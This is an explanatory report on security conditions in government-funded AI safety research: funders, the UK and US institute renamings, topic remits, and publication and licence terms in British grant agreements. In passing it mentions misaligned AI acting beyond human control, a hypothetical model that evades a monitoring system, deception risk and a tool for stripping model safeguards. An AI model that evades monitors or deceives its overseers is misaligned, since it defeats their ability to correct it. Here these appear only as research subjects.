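# Security conditions on government-funded AI safety research: publication, classification and choice of topic

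## Who pays for AI safety research and what conditions they attach

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch, alignment, is about building AI that does what people intend without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and correct. Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model behaves as it does, and control researchers design restraints meant to hold even if the model has harmful goals. Others run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or with making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* shows how widely the methods vary: economists at Yale and MIT apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, while a group at Stanford tests a training method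 whose results should be easier to predict.

Some AI safety research needs little beyond salaries, while some needs large amounts of computing power and access to commercial models. Much of it produces nothing to sell, so researchers depend on philanthropies, AI companies and governments for funding.

### The funders and their sums

The philanthropic grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety research by a wide margin. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as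 much as in all of 2025.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, counted a much narrower class of projects than the $168 million covers, so the two figures do not conflict. Comparing the $12 million with the $1 billion would greatly exaggerate the rate of growth.

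The best public source on private funders as a group is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grants platform. Its figures as of 1 November 2026 are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
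| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Four smaller funders add about $33 million for 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which cover somewhat different work.

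AI companies employ their own safety researchers and also support outside work, partly by providing computing power. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new funder in the table, though by November it had not published a list of the AI grants behind Manifund's estimate. The chipmaker NVIDIA has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

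Governments began funding AI safety research later than other funders and with less money. The main British grant fund is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries and awarded 60 projects grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. UK AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as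 unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Two other British sums are larger. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, but this is for the institute's own testing and research, not for grants to outsiders. UK AISI was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

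In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a programme called AI Forge in June 2026. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. AI Forge funds university-led research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate manipulation). According to Manifund, an award in the programme's second funding cycle is about $1.5 million over one year.

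### Dependence on a few donors, and the state as a remedy

Coefficient accounts for roughly 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund counted and about 54% of what it expects in 2026. Even the lower figure understates how concentrated the funding is, because Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is among the backers of Lightcone Commons. A laboratory can therefore have several funders and still depend on a small group of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from an independent safety laboratory, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all in the table above, among the laboratory's main supporters.

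One worry about this arrangement is that researchers whom these funders overlook, or whose approach they think mistaken, have few other places to go. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research instead of through applications, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis work in much the same way. Another worry is that if one dominant funder makes a mistake, much of the field will make it too. Coefficient's expansion, for example, rests in part on a belief that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though it admits the uncertainty and has teams that plan for slower progress. Grantees may also become more cautious about what they say publicly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

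A company that pays for safety research has a conflict of interest, because it has a stake in what the researchers find out about its products.

Government funding seems to solve much of this. A government does not sell the models under study, and it can run an open competition with published criteria. UK AISI, for example, scored every Alignment Project application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength, then sent the shortlisted ones to expert reviewers. A government can also pay for work that the market ignores. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many problems that matter for national security get little attention because they have no immediate commercial use.

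So far the Alignment Project is small compared with private funding, and some of its own money is private. At the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), its £27 million is about $36 million, a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August. About a fifth of the £27 million comes from OpenAI. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports a contribution of up to $1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute for Canadian research, but Manifund found no published breakdown by backer, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the fund is taxpayers' money. People also move between government and privately funded research. Geoffrey Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, and called alignment urgent and under-resourced. A year later Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation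 led by Irving, which is about as much as the extra £120 million for the whole of UK AISI.

The public bodies now paying for AI safety research often have national security in their remit. They treat AI risk mainly as a matter of national security, which affects whom they fund, which questions they fund, and what researchers may publish. The conditions in each award, and how often the state uses the powers it reserves, determine whether a field that moves from private donors to these funders gains independence or exchanges one set of limits for another.

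### Five kinds of condition

A public funder can attach conditions of five kinds:

- Limits on topic: the funder pays only for questions that fall within its remit.
- Publication control: the funder sees results before release and may have the power to delay or stop them.
- Intellectual-property terms: the agreement settles who owns the code, data and inventions, and who else may use them.
- Export and nationality rules: the law or the agreement restricts which countries' citizens may take part in the work or receive its results.
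- Clearance and classification: the government vets the people who may see certain information and forbids them to share it with anyone else.

Private funders also attach some of these conditions. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, required grantees in its 2026 round to release all funded work as open source. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, a company's programme, accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain. But private funders can impose conditions only through an agreement, which the researcher can decline to sign. Export controls and classification are backed by law, so they can bind a researcher who never took government money, and they do not lapse when an award ends.

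Limits on topic are the easiest to see in advance because funders publish them. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* restricted the Alignment Project to research on preventing AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, or on designing systems that do not attempt such actions. That scope leaves room for a great deal of mathematics and computer science, but much less for a study of, say, how AI affects wages. AI Forge has an even narrower scope, which DARPA (2026) describes as foundational research on needs unique to national security.

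The term "review" can refer to two different powers over publication. Under publication review, the funder sees a paper before release and may comment, but the researcher decides whether to publish. Publication approval means the paper cannot be released without the funder's consent.

Suppose a team finds a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a commercial model. A funder with a right of review can read the draft and ask the team to leave out the working details. The team may well agree, but it can still publish them if it thinks other researchers need them to check the result. A funder with a right of approval can make the omission a condition of release or withhold the whole paper. If the agreement sets no deadline for an answer, the funder can also block publication by not replying. A right of review can still involve a waiting period that makes a team miss a conference or lose priority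 to a rival, but that period has an end date. Whether a clause creates a right of review or of approval depends on who decides when the funder and the researcher disagree, not on the clause's title.

### Grants, contracts and in-house research

Governments pay for research through grants, procurement contracts and the salaries of their own staff, and the conditions usually become stricter in that order.

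A grant supports a project that the researcher proposed. The funder chooses among proposals and checks on progress, but it is not buying the result. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project in 2025, and even these small grants came with supervision. According to the institute's *Grants*, the research had to fit the institute's remit, and grantees had to provide progress reports and hold regular meetings with the institute. The institute paid monthly in arrears once a grantee had reported on its milestones, so a university had to spend its own money first and claim it back. The AI Security Institute's (2025) notice for the fund on the government's procurement site lists the procedure as a grant and the contract type as "Not applicable".

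Under a procurement contract, the government is a customer that specifies what it wants, such as a test of a model's hacking skills or monitoring software, and pays for delivery. Customers generally want rights over what they buy, and a government that commissions a test of hacking skills has an obvious reason to want a say in who reads the results. Reuters reported that the British package of October 2026 set aside £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, so more safety researchers may soon work under such terms.

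In-house researchers are government employees. Their employer sets the research questions, normally owns the work, decides what can be released, and can require them to hold a security clearance. In return, they get resources that outsiders struggle to obtain. For example, UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, advertises priority access to the leading models as a benefit of working there.

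The order is only a tendency. A grant from a defence agency can require approval before publication, while a contract for an unclassified literature survey may let its author publish everything. AI Forge is harder to place. A nonprofit will administer the programme's central forum, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary from a consultancy that advises applicants for federal money, adds that participants should expect to share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. A university that joins on those terms would need to read the forum's rules as closely as the award.

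## Checking the funder's remit: which risks a security body will pay to study

A researcher considering public money should check the funder's remit first, because a proposal outside it will fail however good it is. The broadest descriptions of a remit are the least useful. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes UK AISI's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI. Ministers said in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias, even though a study of racial bias in hiring software would seem to fit that mission.

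An applicant can learn more from ministerial statements and calls for proposals. Ministers sometimes name topics that a body will not cover. A call lists which topics are eligible, which ones the funder prefers, and how it will choose between proposals. Comparing a funder's latest call with its earlier ones also helps, because the funder may have dropped a topic without announcing it.

The 2025 renamings of UK AISI and US CAISI both reflected a security framing (treating AI risk mainly as a national security issue), but the two governments differed on which risks it covered.

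### The renaming of the British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and gave it a remit that ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a 2024 call for research, before it was renamed, the institute described its subject as a "wide spectrum of AI risks".

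Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would study: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and closer links with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

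Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave reasons for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months in the abilities that matter most to national security, that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that Britain could not benefit from AI without reducing its dangers. He added that his department was already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme to develop remedies for discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption.

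In the letter, Kyle also cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Alignment research could therefore still fall within a security institute's remit, and five months later UK AISI launched the Alignment Project.

Kyle promised at the time that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) also described the new name as a better match for priorities the staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description or with the grants the institute had offered a few months earlier, and the remit did change for outside researchers seeking funding.

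Earlier in the week of the announcement, JD Vance, the US vice president, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle did not give either event as a reason.

### The renaming of the American institute

The American change had as much to do with industrial competition as with security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June 2025 and complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". US CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and became industry's main government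 contact for testing AI. Its duties include checking rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors, assessing the state of international competition, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

US CAISI also tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Officials do not seem to read "demonstrable" strictly, since US CAISI takes part in AI Forge, which funds interpretability and control research. A strict reading would include a model's ability to help with hacking, which researchers can demonstrate today, but would exclude much alignment research, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

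NIST had begun to change its vocabulary earlier. According to a press report in March 2025, it told its research partners to drop terms such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness". A month later, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research partnership that had included more than 280 organisations.

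The renamed consortium still has bias on its programme, but with a new purpose. NIST lists a task group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, which will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The group will look for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Some of its methods may well suit a study of unfair lending, but NIST has organised the work around the needs of analysts rather than those of borrowers wrongly refused loans.

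Remits like these can change with the government. The National (2026) reported the consortium's new name alongside the 2024 Republican platform, in which the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and accused it of imposing "radical left-wing ideas". A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make US CAISI more secure by writing it into law, and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because the centre's exact needs were not yet known. An authorisation only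 permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the American institute changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw its core mission continuing with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's reading fits better for a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, while Carvao's fits better for one who studies misinformation or discrimination, given what the administration told NIST to delete.

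### The argument over a security remit

Kyle's main argument was that the institute should focus on the most serious risks. Axios quoted a statement that it was "doubling down" on the areas where AI presents them. A public body has limited staff, and a weapon that kills thousands of people is worse than most other things AI could help someone do.

Kyle also appealed to legitimacy, calling the protection of citizens the main job of any government. More specifically, the statement to Parliament said that the institute's staff do not see deciding what counts as bias or discrimination as central to their work. People disagree about those questions on political grounds, and a technical body that rules on them will make enemies. American experience lends this some support. An administration that attacked "censorship" kept testing models for security risks, and a House committee whose members disagree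 about much else voted unanimously to make the centre permanent.

A security body can also offer access to AI companies and security agencies. Kyle stressed the institute's work with AI companies, which lets the government test new capabilities, and its ties to the cyber security centre and the defence laboratory. US CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the intelligence services. A university group studying whether a model would help an attacker in practice could learn a lot from people whose job is to track attackers.

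Security grounds can also justify funding alignment research. When the Alignment Project began, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI told Transformer that misaligned and highly capable systems could act "beyond our ability to control". On this view, it matters little to the public whether a cyberattack comes from a hostile state or from an AI system that nobody instructed to attack.

Critics object that a security remit leaves out some of the harms AI can cause. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Intelligence agencies and police forces have a reason to fund research on weapons and fraud, but no security service is responsible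 for a family that loses its benefits because a computer wrongly flagged it. If the main public funder of AI safety research answers to security ministers, research on such errors may go unfunded.

For economic reasons, ministers wanted the public to trust AI enough to adopt it. Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against it. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, worried that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the choices about that data by themselves.

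Kyle replied that other programmes were dealing with bias. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether other funders have put comparable money into the topics the institute gave up.

### What the institute funded before and after

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, shows what the older remit allowed. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's answers for applicants, distinguished model safety (making AI models themselves safer) from systemic safety (protecting the society that uses them). The scheme was for systemic safety, and its "deliberately broad" scope included risks to the economy, infrastructure, education, the media, the law and health. One aim was to reach groups that the institute barely knew or had underestimated.

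Shortlisting ended before the institute was renamed, and it announced the 20 winners under its new name. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists every project title. Sorting the projects by main subject takes some judgement because several would fit under two headings.

| Main subject of the project | Number of awards |
|---|---|
| Safe use in one sector (finance, health, courts, hazardous industry, vehicles) | 5 |
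| How AI agents compete and cooperate | 3 |
| Workers, skills and public-sector staff | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 |
| Security of AI agents and of the systems that run models | 2 |
| How AI should make hard choices | 1 |
| Investigation of AI incidents | 1 |
| Resilience and accountability in general | 1 |

No title mentions bias, fairness, discrimination or freedom of speech, though some of the projects, such as the one on AI in judicial decisions, may well touch on them. The scheme had not produced a line of fairness grants for the renaming to cut off, but fairness researchers lost the chance to apply for future money. No title mentions weapons either. One of the two misinformation projects already dealt with security. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how disinformation during security incidents could lead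 to public disorder.

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, 19 days after the renaming. In the UK government's announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers promised £5 million for "areas critical to the UK’s national security". Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for grant-seekers, names four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three concern the models themselves, so the emphasis had moved away from systemic safety. Societal resilience still left room for systemic work, and the government gave failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as examples. A hospital researcher could still propose a study of how an AI failure might disrupt care, but would have found it harder to justify a study of whether the same system serves some patients worse than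 others.

The Alignment Project's whole fund went to research on AI models. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits eligibility to research that contributes to alignment and control, so all 60 awards address one or the other. One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. According to the AI Security Institute, the checking component's training discourages it from pursuing goals of its own, which should reduce the risk of deception.

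The sums also changed, from at most £4 million for twenty systemic grants of up to £200,000 each to £27 million for the Alignment Project. Alignment research clearly gained under the security name, but it is less certain how much the name caused the gain, because AI companies and philanthropies supplied part of the money and many of them already wanted alignment research. The institute had told systemic applicants to expect a second phase of larger grants building on the first, but its next two funds were the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project.

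Kyle's assurance about bias is harder to confirm. Public money for fair AI still exists. In January 2026, RAI UK (2026), a British programme for responsible AI, announced 11 projects to help organisations use AI safely and fairly in areas such as healthcare, education and justice. Together they received close to £200,000, which is about the maximum for a single Systemic Safety Grant and far less than £27 million. This was one small round from one funder, so it is weak evidence of total British spending on fairness.

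The department whose programmes Kyle cited was broken up in July 2026 and no longer exists. Responsibility for online misinformation went to the culture department, but the UK government did not state in its fact sheet which department would take over the fairness and assurance work. A researcher told in 2025 to look elsewhere in the same department would now have to find out which department to ask.

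In the United States, the National Science Foundation is the obvious alternative to a security funder. According to its *Super Intelligence*, NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" because of an executive order of September 2026. The money supports fundamental research, national AI research institutes, a pilot scheme for shared computing, and training. NSF also funds work on the economic and social effects of widespread AI use, which could cover much of what security bodies leave out. None of these is specifically an AI safety programme. NSF's most explicit recent commitment to safety research appears to be AI Forge, which also has a national security remit. Applicants should search under both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence", since NSF's own link to "SI" funding still searches for the older term.

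On this evidence, the critics are right that a security remit moves money away from research on harms to particular groups of people, although UK AISI had given that research little money before. Among the institute's past topics, the effects of AI on work, courts and privacy have most clearly lost support. Kyle's claim of focus also holds up, in that the institute put far more money into a problem that few public bodies had funded. Neither government has shown that a funder of similar size has taken over the topics its institute dropped.

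### Signs of a narrowed remit

The wording of a funder's priorities is usually the first sign of its remit. In 2024 UK AISI asked how AI might harm particular parts of society, but by July 2025 its concern was threats to "our collective security", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover harm to only one group. A funder may also accept work it hasn't listed as a priority. UK AISI wrote that it would welcome projects outside its detailed list of alignment problems so long as they addressed one of its two main questions.

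A funder's remit can shrink while its assessment criteria stay the same. The Systemic Safety Grants required proposals to be innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable, and the Alignment Project kept those four tests and added one for the strength of the team. But "relevant" meant helping society to withstand the effects of AI in the 2024 grants, and helping to align or control a model in the 2025 project. To be actionable under the Alignment Project, a proposal needed clear outputs and a route to their use, including how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. The government wanted "clear, tangible security solutions" from the Challenge Fund. Researchers who measure a harm without offering a remedy would find either standard difficult to meet.

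A joint fund can have criteria that applicants never see. Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, each backer of the Alignment Project could review and score proposals by its own standards. An applicant might meet all five published criteria and still not appeal to the company or philanthropy that would be paying. Before writing the full proposal, applicants may want to ask which backer is likely to fund the project.

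The people who choose the winners matter as much as the criteria. For the Systemic Safety Grants, two public research funders recruited more than 150 outside reviewers, who cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI made the final choice. This was the broadest of the three schemes even though a security executive chaired its panel, which is a reason not to infer too much from one person's employer.

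AI Security Institute staff had a larger role in the Alignment Project. They assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent about four weeks helping to refine the proposal but did not sit on the panel that assessed the final version. Sponsors could improve a weak plan, but they could also steer it towards the institute's interests, so a researcher should keep the original draft to see how much the research question has changed. The institute also used sponsors for the Challenge Fund.

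Advisers can shape a fund before anyone applies. The AI Security Institute named seven people to guide the Alignment Project's direction. Most are computer scientists, including Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The others include Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and a psychologist at New York University. None is a lawyer, labour economist, specialist in discrimination or intelligence official. This mix suits a fund for technical alignment research, but it would not suit one that claimed to cover all of AI safety. Bengio also founded an organisation that won a grant. The award went through expert reviewers and a moderation board, and Bengio's two roles are not evidence that Bengio influenced it. The overlap does show how small the field is, and an applicant can reasonably ask a funder how it handles such cases.

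Some topics will remain doubtful after this reading. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) collects questions from applicants, including whether the project would accept policy studies, data privacy, hardware security, or research into new threats as opposed to defences. Documents of this kind are the best place to look for a funder's decisions on borderline subjects. The institute encouraged anyone still unsure to apply and let it decide. The main written parts of a first-stage application had a combined limit of 1,200 words, so finding out took much less work than preparing a full proposal.

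## Reading a grant agreement: the British alignment research contract

In August 2025 DSIT, the science and technology department to which UK AISI then belonged, published a template of the agreement it would ask Alignment Project grantees to sign, with blanks for the sum, the dates and the research. Applicants can therefore study the terms before applying. The agreement covers only the projects that DSIT itself paid for, so teams funded by the Alignment Project's other backers, such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute or a company, may have to sign something different.

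The agreement consists of a short letter, 30 paragraphs of terms in Annex 1, and further annexes with the application, project description, performance measures and budget. Paragraph numbers below refer to Annex 1 unless stated otherwise. Where the documents conflict, the letter prevails over the terms, and the terms prevail over the application. A team that promised in its application to release all its code therefore can't rely on that promise if a term contradicts it. A special condition, such as a limit on publication, would most likely appear in the letter or the project description, which are both mostly blank in the template. The AI Security Institute says successful applicants had two weeks to sign, so a university lawyer has little time to read the completed version.

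The published template is unfinished. Many of its cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist, including the one that should identify the government's powers when a grantee defaults. An official's comment about whether a clause needs changing is still in the margin. A contracts office should ask for a corrected copy before anyone signs. Holders of older grants should also ask which department now exercises DSIT's rights, since DSIT no longer exists.

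Much of the text is not specific to AI. The government guidance *Grant Agreements* strongly recommends that departments start from a Cabinet Office template, the *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025). Comparing DSIT's template with this model shows which of DSIT's terms are routine. The Cabinet Office published this version in December 2025, four months after DSIT's template, so some differences may reflect later changes to the model rather than DSIT's choices.

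### Publication and confidentiality

No paragraph of the agreement requires the government's consent before a grantee publishes an academic paper or gives officials a period to review a draft, so these terms alone give the government neither publication approval nor publication review. The cost of publishing and publicising results is eligible expenditure in a research grant (5.3.1), although the department's grant manager decides whether a grant counts as one. The AI Security Institute lists research papers and code among the outputs it will accept, and it asked applicants to explain how they would share their findings.

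The confidentiality clause makes this less certain. "Confidential Information" means information that one party discloses to the other, including "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". A grantee reports to the department every month, so most of its results will soon count as Confidential Information. Under paragraph 12.1, the grantee may not disclose Confidential Information "belonging to the Authority" (the department) without prior written consent. Whether this covers the grantee's results depends on who they belong to, and the agreement does not define "belonging".

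The reading that favours the researcher is the better one. Paragraph 17.2 gives the grantee all rights in the material it produces, including reports, information and know-how. If the results belong to the grantee, paragraph 12.1 does not apply to them. The government would also have little reason to pay for publication if every result were a government secret. A department that wanted to block a paper could argue that the definition mentions project results only because someone must keep them confidential. But the definition also protects the grantee. For example, when the department publishes a grant agreement, it must remove the grantee's confidential information as well as its own (12.2).

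Results that depend on material the government supplied are harder to classify as confidential or not. Each team has a research sponsor at UK AISI, and they typically have a monthly call. Suppose the sponsor shares unpublished tests in which a model evaded a monitoring system, and the team uses them to design a better monitor. The tests belong to the government. The definition of confidential information also covers information "derived from" it, so officials could argue that the team needs consent to explain the weakness that its monitor corrects. If the sponsor also wrote some of the code, ownership would be even less clear. A team can reduce this risk by recording what the government gives it and asking, each time, whether it may publish results that rely on the material.

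The *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* has almost the same definition and the same duty (paragraph 11.1), so DSIT did not write this wording to control alignment research, and the ambiguity exists in government grants on many subjects. The ambiguity matters more to a safety researcher than to most grantees, because a safety result often describes a weakness that someone could exploit.

Applicants asked whether publications would need approval. The AI Security Institute answered that it would decide any restrictions "case-by-case", depending on the funding source and project type. It said projects with venture capital might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information. It advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results, but said in the same document that the agreement is "typically not negotiable". An applicant could therefore face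 a restriction that is not in the template and have little chance of changing it.

The letter lists the documents that make up the agreement, and these answers are not among them. A team that published without asking would not breach the agreement for that reason alone, though it might annoy the people who approve its monthly payments. It is safer to ask before signing and get the answer in writing.

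ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme and belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, has clearer terms than DSIT. Universities sign ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), under which ARIA treats what it learns about the results as the grantee's confidential information (clause 7.2). The letter binds both sides to confidentiality (11.1), whereas DSIT's contract binds only the grantee. Clause 12.3 of DSIT's contract lets the department pass a grantee's unpublished work to other departments and to consultants who need it, provided they agree to keep it confidential.

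A university must tell ARIA about a publication 30 days ahead where practicable, and always at least 48 hours ahead (15.7). This is a mild form of publication review, because its stated purpose is to discuss whether to file a patent first and ARIA has no power to refuse. ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), for researchers who work outside any organisation, goes further in favour of openness by requiring them to publish or publicly report their results within 18 months of the end of funding (7.5). They may delay to protect confidential information or intellectual property, but need ARIA's written consent to delay for any other substantial reason. None of these terms resembles the approval clauses in some American awards.

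### Ownership of the results

The grantee owns what it produces (17.2), and the government receives a licence to use it (17.3). The licence is non-exclusive, so the grantee can still publish, sell or give away the work. It is also irrevocable, royalty-free and worldwide, and the government can sub-license the same rights to others. Its stated purpose is to support "other projects", but this hardly limits it, because the paragraph defines "use" to include publishing the material and selling products that contain it to anyone in the world.

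The licence changes almost nothing for a mathematician who proves a theorem and posts the proof online. It matters more to a team that builds a tool for stripping safeguards from commercial models. The government could give the tool to a police force or a defence laboratory, or publish working details that the team had decided to hold back, and the team could not withdraw permission for either. Researchers who take security money usually worry about secrecy, but under this paragraph they may have as much reason to worry about unwanted release. A team has reason to consider this before it uses the grant to build a dangerous tool.

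The AI Security Institute told applicants that the licence would go to "the Alignment Project", a coalition whose members include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, but the template grants it only to the department. The difference may have little practical effect, since the department can sub-license the work to any member. If a start-up hopes to sell its monitoring software, a possible customer might therefore be able to get it from the government instead.

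The licence may also cover far more than the project. The Cabinet Office model limits the material to what the grantee produces "in relation to the Funded Activities". DSIT's definition omits those words and covers all material that the grantee produces during the funding period. The grantee is normally the university, so a literal reading would give the government a licence to the work of every department. DSIT is very unlikely to have intended this. The agreement does treat intellectual property unconnected with the project as a separate category, but paragraph 17.1 covers only its ownership and does not exclude it from the licence. Restoring the missing words would correct this.

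Under ARIA's terms the university also owns the results, or its individual researchers do if that is the university's policy (15.3). ARIA's intellectual-property clauses contain no general licence like DSIT's. ARIA may copy and adapt a grantee's reports for its own internal use (7.3), and otherwise seeks a return for the country if the work makes money:

- Grantees should commercialise results where they can (16.1).
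- Government bodies must be able to buy the resulting products at prices no higher than other customers pay (16.7).
- A university that licenses results commercially to a foreign company must collect an extra 25% and pass it to ARIA, so a £100 royalty becomes £125 (16.4 and 16.5).
- A university that puts results into a start-up may take either a stake of up to 10% or a capped royalty (16.9).

Before licensing or transferring results, the grantee must also consider the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which ministers can block some transfers of sensitive technology (12.5). ARIA's terms are less demanding than DSIT's for a team that publishes everything freely, but a team that hopes to found a company has more to consider, especially if its likely buyers are American.

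### Changes to the project

A grantee may not change the funded activities (2.2), but the department may change both their scope and the size of the grant without the grantee's agreement, provided it gives reasonable written notice (2.4). The Cabinet Office's model agreement includes the same power and leaves the number of days' notice blank. Ordinary research funding also carries similar terms. UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, reserves the right to vary its standard conditions.

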